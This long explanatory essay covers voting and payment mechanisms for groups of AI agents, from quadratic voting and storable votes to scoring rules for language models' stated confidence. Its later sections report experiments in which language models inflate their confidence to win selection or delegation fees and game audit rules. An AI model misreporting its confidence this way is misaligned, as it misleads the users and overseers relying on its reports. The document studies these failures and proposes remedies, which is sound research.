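Agent 1, with stakes of 3 in the trip and 4 in dinner, buys 6 votes on the trip and 8 on dinner. Agent 3 cares twice as much about both, with stakes of 6 and 8, but buys the same number of votes on each. Agent 2 doesn't care about dinner and puts all 10 of its votes on B. A wins the trip vote 12 to 10.

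Equal credits are therefore another way to normalize utilities. They remove the advantage of wealth, but they also hide that agent 3 has twice as much at stake as agent 1. The result also depends on what else is on the ballot. If agent 3's stake in dinner were 18 instead of 8, and nothing about the trip changed, it would have only 3.2 votes for the trip, and B would win by 10 to 9.2.

### Surveys and a legislature

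Most evidence on quadratic voting comes from surveys, where it is an alternative to the Likert scale, which offers answers such as "strongly agree" and "disagree". In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) asked a representative sample of Americans about ten policies, randomly assigning each person to one of three methods. The first was a Likert question that measured the strength of support or opposition in three steps. The second added a question about how important the issue was to the respondent, with five possible answers. The third gave people 100 credits to buy votes for or against the ten policies at quadratic prices.

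Respondents could then act on their opinions, for example by donating to a group that campaigns for gun control or writing to a senator about a minimum wage bill. A good measure of intensity should predict who acts. Both of the richer methods predicted this better than the plain Likert question, and quadratic voting improved on it most consistently. Quadratic voting separated people who would all have picked the same answer on a scale. Its votes also distinguished between people who would benefit from a policy and people it would not affect, while Likert answers revealed little about this.

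The experiment shows that a budget can help people express which issues matter most to them. It doesn't test the theory of strategic purchases, because the votes decided nothing. Cavaillé and colleagues also point out that two people who each spend 9 credits on a policy may not care about it equally. *I can show what I really like* reports two further randomized experiments with online workers and also favors quadratic surveys over Likert scales, if respondents get enough credits.

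Better measurement doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Bassetti, Chen and Dias ran a field pilot in Brisbane, Australia, reported in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* They randomly assigned suburbs to a quadratic or a Likert survey, sent city councilors a summary of one or the other, and recorded the councilors' votes on ten issues. Councilors' support for a proposal rose with citizens' support, with a slope of 0.74 for the quadratic surveys and 0.71 for the Likert surveys. The difference was too small to detect, but with only about 25 councilors, the pilot could have missed a useful effect.

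Democrats in Colorado's state House used quadratic voting in 2019 to set budget priorities. In 2018, they had each received 15 votes to cast for 15 bills they wanted to fund. According to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, this produced what one representative called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. In 2019, the 41 members instead got 100 tokens each to spend on 107 bills. BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that a bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin and that nobody spent all 100 tokens on one bill.

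The method spread to other caucuses and to state agencies. RadicalxChange, which helped design the process and built software for it, says the method gave leaders clear priorities in each of five years. But a clear ranking isn't necessarily correct, and nobody tested the two methods on the same bills. The results were only advisory, and leaders sometimes funded bills that had done badly in the vote.

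The polls were anonymous, which led to a lawsuit. In January 2024, a Denver judge ruled that they broke the state's open meetings law, as Roberts reports in *Lawmakers' use of anonymous 'quadratic voting' system violates Colorado's open meetings law*. The judge called quadratic voting "a useful tool" and prohibited only its use without the transparency the law requires. A public body may therefore have to choose between openness and secrecy, which makes it harder for voters to react to each other's purchases. A group of software agents could keep purchases sealed during the vote and publish them afterwards.

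The forum LessWrong used quadratic voting in earlier years of its yearly review of posts. An organizer of the review later wrote in *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?* that a simple seven-point vote seemed good enough and that a second system didn't seem worth the added complexity. Software agents can easily do the arithmetic, but they can also easily calculate when buying slightly more votes would change the result.

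### Language models as quadratic voters

Very few trials have used AI agents as quadratic voters. The clearest example is *Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026), in which three language models answer a question, score each other's answers, and then revise their own over several rounds. In each round, each model divides 100 points between the other two models' answers, without being told which model wrote which. The program takes the square root of each share, so 64 and 36 points count as 0.8 and 0.6, while 100 points on one answer count as 1. The answer with the highest average score wins the round.

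On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, three small open models reached 82.5% in their best round with the quadratic budget and 78.3% without it. The best of the three models scored 74.2% alone. The gain from the budget is promising, but it amounts to little more than one of the competition's 30 problems.

The experiment also leaves most of the theory untested, because all three models shared the goal of finding the correct answer, had nothing to gain from exaggerating, and got no benefit from saving points. The square root dampened strong opinions so that no single judge could dominate the scores.

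Other studies of voting by language models use different rules. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* gave each agent ten points to divide among solutions, each counting as one vote, and the benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues covers five rules but not quadratic voting. No published trial appears to have tested quadratic voting among AI agents with conflicting aims. It is therefore unknown whether such agents would buy votes in proportion to their stakes, estimate *p* sensibly, or notice when their votes could decide the outcome.

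### Collusion

Agents that want the same option can gain by buying votes together. Agent 1's votes for A also help agent 3, but agent 1 ignores this benefit when it acts alone. If the two pool their interests, each counts their joint stake of 9 and buys 0.2 × 9/2 = 0.9 votes, which raises their total from 0.9 to 1.8. Weyl shows that, in general, a coalition of *M* members buys *M* times as many votes as its members would buy separately.

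In the family, collusion between agents 1 and 3 only makes A's victory safer. But if agent 1's stake were 1 instead of 3, B should win by 0.8 to 0.7. If agents 1 and 3 then colluded, they would buy 1.4 votes between them and A would win.

Weyl estimates that three to seven colluders could do serious damage even in a vote of California's size if they were the most extreme voters on one side and nobody else suspected them. He admits that in this worst case quadratic voting is hardly better than the Clarke tax, which two colluders can defeat.

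His main reply is that coalition members have a reason to cheat on each other. Agent 1 has agreed to buy 0.9 votes, but its own best purchase is 0.3. Buying only 0.3 saves it 0.72 units and loses it an expected benefit of just 0.6 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.36. In a large population, every coalition has this weakness when the two sides are evenly matched. When one side is the clear favorite, members who plan to buy the election have less reason to defect, because each member's votes make the others' votes more useful. But Weyl estimates that a stable conspiracy in his California example would need nearly 100 people, and the authorities would have a good chance of noticing it. Other voters who suspect a conspiracy can also buy more votes to stop it.

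These replies are weaker for software, because the possibility of defection protects a group only if its agents really answer to different principals.

### One agent posing as many

Pretending to be several voters is a more serious problem, because the quadratic price rewards it directly. If an agent splits *v* votes equally among *k* identities, it pays

*k* · (*v*/*k*)² = *v*²/*k*.

The 0.95 votes that let agent 2 overturn the family's decision cost 0.90 if one identity casts them, 0.45 if two split them equally and 0.09 if ten do. With enough identities, the total cost approaches zero. Giving every account the same number of credits is no safer, since each new account comes with its own budget. One account with 100 credits can buy 10 votes on a decision, while ten such accounts can buy 100 in total.

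The problem is familiar to organizations that vote on a blockchain, where a voter can divide its holdings among many wallets. Circle, a digital currency company, notes that without a barrier to splitting, an attacker could get unlimited votes under quadratic voting. It also modeled barriers such as transaction fees and minimum wallet sizes. It found that if votes depend only on wallet size, an attacker's voting power can always grow at least in proportion to its holdings.

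A fee for each identity doesn't keep the price of votes quadratic. If each identity costs *f* to set up, *v* votes split evenly across *k* identities cost *v*²/*k* + *f·k* in total. This total is lowest when *k* = *v*/√*f*, where it equals 2√*f* · *v*. The price is then linear in votes, and under a linear price the agent with the largest stake controls the outcome. If an identity costs 0.01, votes cost about 0.2 each, and agent 2 can win the family's vote for 0.19 instead of 0.90.

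Weyl replies that only very ambitious fraud could affect a large vote, and that such fraud is easy to detect. This is plausible for people, who would have to register thousands of false voters, but much less convincing for agents, because a program can create thousands of accounts by itself. Quadratic voting still resists duplicate accounts better than the Clarke tax does. Two copies of agent 2 could make C win for free under the tax, while under quadratic voting a second copy only halves the price of a given number of votes.

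As under the Clarke tax, the group needs to know each agent's principal so that it can charge each principal for the sum of its agents' votes. If agent 2's ten copies count as one buyer, their combined 0.95 votes cost 0.90 again. The systems that could link agents from different companies to their principals are still immature. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the technical standards for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, some of which set up registries of agents' identities and reputations. Only 2 of the 13 standards aimed directly at agents were final. A registry also isn't enough if one person can register a hundred agents under different names. The task is much easier for a company that issues all its agents' accounts itself.

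### When the best-informed agent stays silent

Quadratic voting is designed for agents that want different things. In *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas study voters who all want the correct answer but differ in how much they know. They find that quadratic prices can do worse than linear ones in this setting, because a steep price discourages well-informed voters from using their knowledge.

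Their two-voter model shows how. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 to each of two agents. Agent 1 is right 90% of the time and agent 2 is right 60% of the time. They can buy only whole votes, and a tie counts as a wrong decision. If agent 2 has already bought one vote, agent 1 faces these choices:

| Agent 1 buys | Chance of a correct decision | Agent 1's gain, linear price | Agent 1's gain, quadratic price |
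|---|---|---|---|
| 0 votes | 60% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 vote | 54% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 votes | 90% | 7.0 | 5.0 |

At a linear price, agent 1 buys two votes and overrules agent 2. At a quadratic price, the second vote is too expensive, so agent 1 abstains and agent 2, which is less accurate, decides. The group would do better if agent 1 bought one vote and agent 2 bought none. That outcome is also stable, but the rule doesn't lead the agents to it.

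The example depends on agents buying only whole votes and on how the group breaks ties. If agent 1 could buy 1.1 votes, it would pay 1.21 and overrule agent 2 at a quadratic price too. According to the paper's appendix, the same problem arises when a tie keeps the status quo, which is right half the time. But agent 1 would then gain 6.5 by buying one vote and only 6 by abstaining, so abstaining would not be stable. The appendix's conditions for a stable outcome also imply this.

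The general worry still holds after these corrections. An agent that pays for its votes bears the whole cost of correcting a mistake, while everyone shares the benefit. If two agents can talk, agent 2 can let agent 1 decide. But in a larger group, several well-informed agents may each wait for another to pay. Charging for votes also achieves little when no agent has a reason to exaggerate, and a system can weight votes by each agent's record of accuracy without charging the agents.

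Groups whose aims partly conflict are harder to judge. In an example from Weyl, voters have both private interests and information about the common good, and quadratic voting reveals that information while majority rule does not. Coding agents such as Alice's and Bob's could pool their forecasts without charging for votes, then buy votes only on the priorities they still disagree on.

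## Point budgets spread over many decisions

In quadratic voting with equal credits, voters spread a budget over several decisions. Other rules extend this idea by giving each agent a stock of points or extra votes for a whole series of decisions, without any payments. An agent that exaggerates on one decision then has less influence on later ones.

### A meeting scheduler that taxes points

*A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) describes a program that schedules meetings within an organization. An administrator gives each user a starting balance of "convenience points". Users state how many points each time slot is worth to them, up to their balance, and the slot with the highest total wins. If a user's report changes which slot wins, the program deducts a Clarke tax from that user's points.

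In one example, three users have balances of 5, 4 and 7 points:

| | Morning | Midday | Evening | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| User 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| User 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 5 | |

The meeting takes place at midday, and user 3 has a net gain of 4 − 1 = 3. If user 3 hid its value for midday, the morning would win, but the tax would rise to 5 and its gain would fall to 2. User 1 loses the vote but keeps all its points for the next one.

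The administrator regularly gives everyone the same number of new points. These top-ups must not depend on how anyone voted, or users would vote to increase them. Under the original Clarke tax, the group lost real money, but this system can destroy the points it collects without harming the group, because they have no other use.

The scheme needs a closed system, such as a single company. The administrator has to control the supply of points and collect the tax. The administrator also has to see everyone's calendar, because a user who can pretend to be busy can block a slot without being taxed. For the same reason, the person who calls a meeting can't restrict the times on offer. Ephrati and colleagues also assume that a point is worth roughly the same to every user, which is more plausible within one organization.

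They warn that trading points would undermine the mechanism. A user with few meetings could sell points to a busy colleague, so equal top-ups would no longer mean equal influence. Trading would also give points a price in money, so rich users would regain their advantage.

The proof that honesty is best treats each vote separately and counts one point of tax as a loss of one unit of convenience. Over several votes, users can gain by draining each other's balances. Suppose user 1 falsely values the morning at 0.9. Midday still wins, by 8 to 7.9, and user 1 still pays nothing, but user 2's tax rises from 3 to 3.9. User 2 then has 0.1 points left instead of 1, so it will have less say in the next vote. User 1 would need a good idea of the others' reports to try this, which is a reason to keep reports secret.

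### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes for committees that meet regularly to accept or reject proposals. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tests a version in which voters have one regular vote per proposal and a stock of bonus votes they can add whenever they like. The side with more votes wins. Voters learn how much a proposal matters to them only when it comes up.

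With two voters, two proposals and two bonus votes each, a voter's best strategy is to spend both bonus votes on the first proposal if it matters more than average to them, and otherwise save them for the second. The best strategy is much harder to calculate for larger groups and longer series, so the researchers wanted to know whether people could cope.

The researchers recruited 182 students at two Californian universities, who voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row. A computer drew each student's value for each proposal at random between −100 and 100, and students earned money when the group decided their way. The researchers scored the outcomes on a scale where 0 is the result of flipping a coin whenever the group disagrees and 100 is the result of always choosing the side with more total value. They also calculated the score that one vote per proposal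 would have produced with the same values.

Storable votes scored 38 points higher in groups of two, 4 points higher in groups of six and 3 points lower in groups of three. Few students followed the theoretically best strategy, but nearly all cast more votes when they cared more, and the scores were close to what the theory predicted. This is encouraging for agents that can't solve the game exactly.

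Groups of two gain the most because ordinary voting must break ties at random whenever the two voters disagree. In a group of three, a majority always exists, and storable votes can do harm in the last round. Suppose two voters use all their bonus votes on the first of two proposals, and the third saves both of its own. The third voter then has three votes on the last proposal, while the others have one each. Since it can't use the votes later, it will cast all three and outvote the other two, even if it hardly cares about the proposal.

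### Marking exactly half of the decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004) goes further and fixes how often an agent can report each intensity. If the designer knows that a fifth of decisions are urgent for an agent, the agent must call exactly a fifth of them urgent. In the paper's simplest example, two agents face many yes-or-no decisions, and each agent cares strongly about half of them on average. The agents vote on every decision and mark exactly half of them as strong. When they disagree and only one of them marked the decision as strong, that agent wins. If both or neither marked it, a coin flip decides.

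Suppose Alice's and Bob's coding agents disagree about four changes to the login code. Getting its way is worth 2 to Alice's agent on two of the changes and 1 on the other two. It doesn't know which two changes Bob's agent will mark, so each has a 50% chance of carrying Bob's mark. If Alice's agent marks a change, it wins outright when Bob's agent hasn't marked it and half the time when Bob's agent has, a 75% chance in total. If it leaves a change unmarked, its chance is only 25%. A mark therefore adds 50 percentage points wherever it goes, and is worth most on the changes with the larger stakes:

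| Changes that Alice's agent marks | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The two worth 2 | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 |
| One of each | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.0 |
| The two worth 1 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5 |

If the agents could mark as many changes as they liked, both would mark all four. Coin flips would then decide every change, and Alice's agent could expect 3. The limit makes her agent report which changes matter most to it, and it has no reason to report them falsely.

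The budget sometimes forces an honest agent to misreport. An agent that cares strongly about three of the four changes has only two marks, so it has to mislabel one. The share of mislabeled decisions shrinks as the series gets longer. On average, an agent has to mislabel about 4% of 100 decisions, but only about 0.4% of 10,000.

### The limit theorem

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general theorem, which is not restricted to two options or two levels of intensity. Its main conditions are:

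- The group faces *K* decisions of the same kind, and an agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities from each.
- Each agent's preferences come from a distribution that the designer knows. They are independent from one decision to the next and between agents, and don't depend on what other agents know.
- The designer wants to apply an efficient rule, meaning that no other rule would give one agent more expected utility without giving another less.

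The designer applies this rule to the agents' reports, which must match the known frequencies. As *K* grows, an agent that reports as honestly as its budget allows gets close to the utility it would have if everyone were honest, even if the others misreport. Every equilibrium approaches the same result. The share of forced misreports shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*. If the decisions come one after another, the agents must also be patient enough to care about the later ones.

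*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects an error in the 2007 paper's definition of "approximately truthful". The original limit on the number of misreports was too tight, but the theorem holds with a looser one.

With three or more agents, the program also has to check for collusion. It compares the agents' joint reports with the pattern that independent, honest agents would produce, and replaces suspicious reports with random ones. Honest reports from AI agents built on the same model might be similar enough to look like collusion.

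### Few decisions, correlated decisions and a captured agenda

Like voice credits, a budget reveals nothing when there is only one decision, but a few decisions can be enough for a large gain. Jackson and Sonnenschein consider an item that is worth either 1 or 10 to each of two agents, with equal probability. Always giving it to the agent that values it more would yield 7.75 on average. The best rule that links several such decisions achieves the following:

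| Linked decisions | Average value per decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 7.19 |
| 4 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 7.69 |

These gains depend on an agent's stakes varying within the series. If every change is urgent for Alice's agent in the week before a release and none is urgent the week after, a weekly budget can't show the difference. The agent must mark half the changes each week, and it has no reason to choose one half over the other. If agents are correlated, honest reporting can still be nearly an agent's best response when the others report honestly, but it is no longer guaranteed to protect the agent when they don't, and much worse equilibria may exist.

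The designer can also get the frequencies wrong. If an agent has to mark ten of twenty changes as important but only two matter to it, eight unimportant changes will look important. For a designer who doesn't know the distribution, Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest having agents rank all the decisions by importance. Whoever ranked a decision higher wins the disagreement over it. This version still assumes that preferences for the two sides are symmetric.

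An agent that controls the agenda can exploit any of these budgets. Suppose the family uses storable votes, each agent has two bonus votes, and agent 2 decides what to put to a vote and when. It first calls a vote on dinner, and agents 1 and 3 spend their bonus votes because they expect no other important decisions. Agent 2 then calls a surprise vote between itineraries A and B. It has three votes left against their two, so B wins, although A's supporters have 9 units at stake and agent 2 has 8.

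Adding trivial decisions can be just as effective a way to manipulate the outcome. Suppose two coding agents disagree about two changes, and each may mark the one it cares about more. If someone adds two changes that nobody cares about, each agent gets two marks and puts them on the two real changes, so both votes tie and are decided by a coin toss. A full ranking would prevent this, because the agents would rank the trivial changes last. It wouldn't prevent surprise votes called after the agents have spent their points, so the group should publish the agenda before anyone spends them.

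Agents also must not be free to withdraw from individual decisions after reporting. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, a seller has five items worth 8 to it and five worth nothing. It reports the worthless items as valuable and the valuable ones as worthless, so that the worthless items get higher prices, then withdraws the valuable ones from sale. Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest letting agents withdraw only from the whole series of decisions.

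### Karma

Storable votes run out when the series of decisions ends, whereas karma systems are meant for series with no planned end. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes accounts of credits that users can bid but can't trade. The system redistributes whatever the winners pay, so the total stays the same. For example, three agents with 10 credits each might bid 6, 3 and 1 for an hour on a shared processor. The first agent gets the hour and pays 6. If the system splits that payment equally among all three, their new balances are 6, 12 and 12, which leaves the other two better placed to win later hours.

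Most of this work is about allocating items that only one agent can use at a time, which is a narrower problem than choosing one option for everybody. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) shows that a karma economy has a stable equilibrium, but leaves open how users could learn to bid well. Prices must also be able to change. *Quota Marketplace* (2026), on sharing chips for training machine-learning models, criticizes an earlier system, also called Karma, in which one credit always bought the same amount of computing. Its users couldn't spend more credits on an hour before a deadline than on an hour on a quiet day.

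Newer rules make bidding easier and protect an agent even if all the others conspire against it. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule in which each agent either asks for the item or doesn't. A lottery picks a winner among those that ask, and the winner pays more credits when more agents ask. With three equal agents, the price is about 1.33 credits if one asks and 2 if all three do. Over many rounds, an agent that asks whenever its need is in its own top third can secure 62.5% of the value it would get from receiving the item in all of those rounds. No rule can guarantee more than about 63% in general, even if agents never lie.

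Automated agents already use karma in a simple form. In *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026), agents that plan routes settle conflicts in pairs, and a credit balance records how cooperative each has been. The mechanism spread replanning more fairly among the agents without a central planner. But the agents were cooperative, so the result is little evidence of how karma would work among agents that bid strategically for different users. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a hypothetical strategic case in which a personal assistant receives compensation from other agents and spends it on requests that matter more to its user.

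In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) extend credits to goods that several agents can share, such as telescope data. An agent that knows the others want an observation can report a low value and let them pay for it. The researchers assume that automated agents multiply their values by a fixed factor, chosen so that their credits last until the end. With a suitable payment rule, this behavior is an approximate equilibrium, and the result approximates one in which no group could use its own share of observations to make all its members better off. The approximation gets worse as the number of agents grows. It also depends on everyone saving credits. If the others spend theirs early, an agent may do best to do the same, because nobody will be left to share the cost later.

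A language model that starts fresh for each task has no later decisions of its own to save credits for. The credits would have to belong to its user, and the model's instructions would have to include information on how the credits could be used later.

### Equal budgets set the scale

A budget shows how an agent's stake in one decision compares with its stakes in others. Jackson and Sonnenschein rightly stress that agents can report honestly without any comparison of utility between them. But the group still makes such a comparison when it gives every agent the same number of marks. Suppose Alice loses either €2,000 or €1,000 when a decision goes against her, depending on the decision, while Bob loses either €2 or €1. If Bob's agent marks a change and Alice's doesn't, the decision goes Bob's way, which saves him €2 and loses Alice €1,000.

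Equal budgets, like equal voice credits, are therefore a normalization. They treat every agent's total stake over the series as equal, even if some agents care more overall than others. Casella's experiment could not reveal this problem because every student's values came from the same distribution.

Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, shows how often each agent can get what it needs under this normalization. Agents bid credits for one item per round, and the winner's bid disappears. With three agents on equal budgets, one that needs the item equally in every round can secure it about a third of the time, while one that needs it in only 10% of the rounds can secure it in about 90% of those. This seems fair if their needs are equally serious, but the second agent has the same guarantee even if its needs are trivial.

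Csóka proves that, in the long run, no other way of allocating the items could raise every agent's utility by more than 28.3%. This comparison doesn't add up the agents' utilities, so it limits waste that hurts everyone but doesn't rule out a large loss to one agent for a small gain to another.

A designer who knows that some agents have more at stake can give them larger budgets. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) gives each buyer a personal budget, fixed before the buyer learns its values. Ephrati and colleagues let managers' preferences count for more than other users'. The designer can't infer these weights from the agents' spending, because it shows only which decisions matter most to each agent.

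## Paying language-model agents for honest confidence

A group cannot check afterwards how much an agent had at stake, but it can compare the agent's stated confidence with the right answers. It can therefore pay agents according to how well their stated confidence fits the results.

The payment has to be a proper scoring rule, under which an agent expects to earn the most by reporting what it believes. Many natural payments fail this test. Suppose an agent that reports probability *r* gets *r* if its answer is right and 1 − *r* if it is wrong. An agent with belief 0.6 then expects 0.6*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*), which is highest at *r* = 1, so it should claim certainty. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, avoids this. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it pays

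*S* = 1 − (*r* − *y*)².

An agent with belief *q* that reports *r* expects to earn 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)². Its report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *q*. If its belief is 0.6, it expects to earn 0.76 by reporting 0.6 and 0.67 by reporting 0.9.

### Selection and inflated confidence

An agent that cares only about its Brier score does best by reporting its true confidence. But agents often also gain influence by stating their confidence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies six language-model agents that each find documents for a web search and state the probability that their contribution is relevant. Only documents from the two agents that report the highest probabilities reach the final result.

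The researchers first recorded each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence for 200 queries. They then asked the same models for a final confidence under three descriptions of the payoffs, which gave 1,200 reports per condition. One condition repeated the question neutrally, because models often change their answer when asked twice. The last column shows how often agents whose initial confidence had left them outside the top two crossed the original cutoff. Crossing it does not guarantee a place, since at most two agents can win one.

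| Payoff described to the model | Average rise over the neutral repeat | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral repeat) | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from winning a place | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit plus a Brier score | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The Brier score removed about two thirds of the inflation, but half of the agents still crossed the cutoff.

A separate experiment suggests that models inflate their confidence even when given their true chance of success. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model how likely it was to succeed at each task. The model earned a fee whenever a simulated user delegated a task to it, whether or not it succeeded, though failures could reduce the user's trust in it. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

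On real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances, the incentive doubled the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.192. It also halved the difference between the model's average confidence in right and wrong answers, from 0.285 to 0.139. The second effect is worse for a weighted vote, which can still work with inflated confidence as long as right answers get clearly higher confidence than wrong ones.

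### Why small exaggerations pay

Suppose a place is worth *b* to an agent, and the agent has to overstate its belief by *d* to win one. With a score weight of *w*, the lie costs it *w·d²* on average, so it profits whenever

*b* > *w·d²*.

An agent gets the full benefit as soon as it secures a place, while the penalty starts from zero and at first grows very slowly. With *b* = 0.05 and *w* = 1, an agent gains from any overstatement below about 0.22 that secures a place. A larger weight shrinks this range but never eliminates it. Deterring an agent 0.1 below the cutoff requires *w* to be at least 5, and deterring one 0.01 below requires at least 500.

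In the experiment, a place was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1. No agent could overstate by more than 1, so the penalty was too small to deter any lie that would win a place. The models that stayed below the cutoff were therefore more honest, or less calculating, than their payoffs gave them reason to be.

The problem also arises when a single agent needs permission to act. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show that a proper score stops being proper when approval also depends on the report. If the chance of approval equals the report, an agent that values approval at 0.1 overstates by 0.05 under a Brier score with weight 1. This gradual rule avoids the jump, but they prove that, under certain conditions, a supervisor does best with a sharp threshold, the type of rule that makes small lies profitable.

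### Building the remedy

Zhou and colleagues propose audited pivot scoring. A Brier score alone can reward an agent for overstating its confidence when a higher report wins it a place. Suppose three agents compete for one place, which goes to the highest report and is worth 0.05. Agents 1 and 3 report 0.70 and 0.30, and agent 2's true confidence is 0.60. If agent 2 reports honestly, its expected score is 0.760. If it reports 0.71, its expected score falls to 0.748, but winning the place raises its expected total to 0.798.

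- **Cancel the benefit.** The platform deducts 0.05 from whoever wins. Overstating now leaves agent 2 with 0.748, which is already less than it gets for honesty.
- **Charge for displacing others.** The winner pays a Clarke tax, here called the pivot charge. By taking the place from agent 1, agent 2 lowers the others' total reported value from 0.70 to 0, so it pays 0.70.
- **Audit outcomes at random.** The platform checks each contribution with some fixed probability, including those that won no place. If the winner's contribution proves relevant, the winner gets the value of the place, here 1. Agent 2 expects 0.60 from this, which doesn't cover the charge of 0.70.
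- **Add the Brier score.** The same audits determine each agent's score.

The platform divides every payment that depends on an audit by the probability of the audit. If it audits 30% of contributions, it pays 3.33 times the normal amount for each audited one, so the average payment is the same as if it had audited all of them.

Agent 2 now expects 0.748 + 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.648 from overstating and 0.760 from honesty. The pivot charge and the outcome credit have increased the advantage of honesty from 0.012 to 0.112.

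The proof resembles the one for the Clarke tax. Once the platform has cancelled the benefit, agent *i*'s expected payoff is

[*xᵢ·qᵢ* + Σ *xⱼ·rⱼ*] − *Hᵢ* + *w* · (expected score),

where *xᵢ* is the value of the place agent *i* gets, the sum runs over the other agents, and *Hᵢ* is the best total the others could reach without agent *i*. As before, an honest report maximizes the bracket, and agent *i* can't influence *Hᵢ*. Only an honest report also maximizes the expected score, so honesty is the unique best policy whatever the others report, and an error of *d* costs at least *w·d²*.

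Without the score, the bracket would leave an agent with several equally good reports. In one example from the paper, an agent with a belief of 0.165 would do equally well with any report from 0.01 to 0.36, because they all lead to the same assignment of places.

The chance of an audit must not depend on what the agent reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting where it does. A model states how much each part of a question influenced its answer, and an auditor mostly checks the parts the model calls important. Each check can only lower the model's score, so a simulated agent that maximized its score reported that 36.9% of the parts had no influence. When the auditor spread just 10% of the checks evenly, regardless of the reports, the simulated agent was truthful about 98% of the time.

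### The simpler rule from 2011

Cancelling the benefit and paying a Brier score is enough for honesty. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, developed this approach, called compensated proper scoring. In his example, a small-town mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback, so he is tempted to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor pays him a proper score and deducts the value of the kickback if she rents the hall.

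Boutilier proved that every truthful payment in this setting is a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. The mayor therefore can't avoid the deduction, but she can keep her threshold secret, because she only has to promise to deduct whatever benefit the forecaster gets from her decision.

Audited pivot scoring costs more than Boutilier's rule and is harder to explain, so it needs an advantage to justify its use. An agent that calculates perfectly is honest under both, but the two penalize mistakes differently. Near the cutoff, overstating by 0.01 costs an agent 0.0001 under compensated scoring with weight 1. When one place worth 1 is at stake, audited pivot scoring adds as much as 0.01 to that cost.

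### When models choose their own reports

In every test of the two remedies that they reported, Zhou and colleagues gave each model a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report. The tool did not identify the best report, and the model made the final choice. The table shows the results for 200 queries. An exact match means that the reports produced the same ranked pair of winners as the agents' recorded beliefs.

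| | Brier score alone | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the agent's belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Exact matches | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports with the highest listed payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

Both remedies worked far better than the Brier score alone. Compensated scoring produced more exact matches, while audited pivot scoring led to slightly fewer cutoff crossings. These results are compatible because agents can miss an exact match by swapping first and second place without moving anyone across the cutoff.

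Under the Brier score alone, 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff with the tool, compared with 51.6% in the earlier test without it. The payoff table seems to have helped models cheat when cheating raised their payoff. Zhang and Wang's team similarly found that models followed the incentives almost perfectly when they saw a table of payoffs, but much less closely when they only read a description of the rule.

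The test therefore shows mainly that models can pick a high number from a list. The tool also had to know an agent's belief to calculate its payoffs, and an agent that knows its belief could simply report it. It is still unclear whether models would work out for themselves that honest reports earn the highest payoff. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* gives some reason for optimism, since it reports that its agents mentioned dominant strategies unprompted in their reasoning.

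### When an optimizer chooses the reports

In the other experiments, a program chose the report that would earn each agent the most, given the agent's recorded belief. These replays test the rules, not the behavior of language models.

The program reproduced the ranking that honest reports would have given in 99.2% of searches under audited pivot scoring, but in none under the Brier score alone. Search quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.328 to 0.452, close to the 0.453 that honest reports would have achieved. In a second task, six specialist agents tried to diagnose 50 database failures, and two of them could pass on their findings. The success rate for finding the cause rose from 62.7% to 90.7%.

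Good calibration did not prevent strategic reporting. DeepSeek's beliefs were much more accurate than those of the two smaller Qwen models, but under the Brier score alone the program distorted DeepSeek's beliefs more than three times as much as theirs. This difference is not evidence about DeepSeek's honesty, because the size of a profitable lie depends on how far a belief is from the cutoff.

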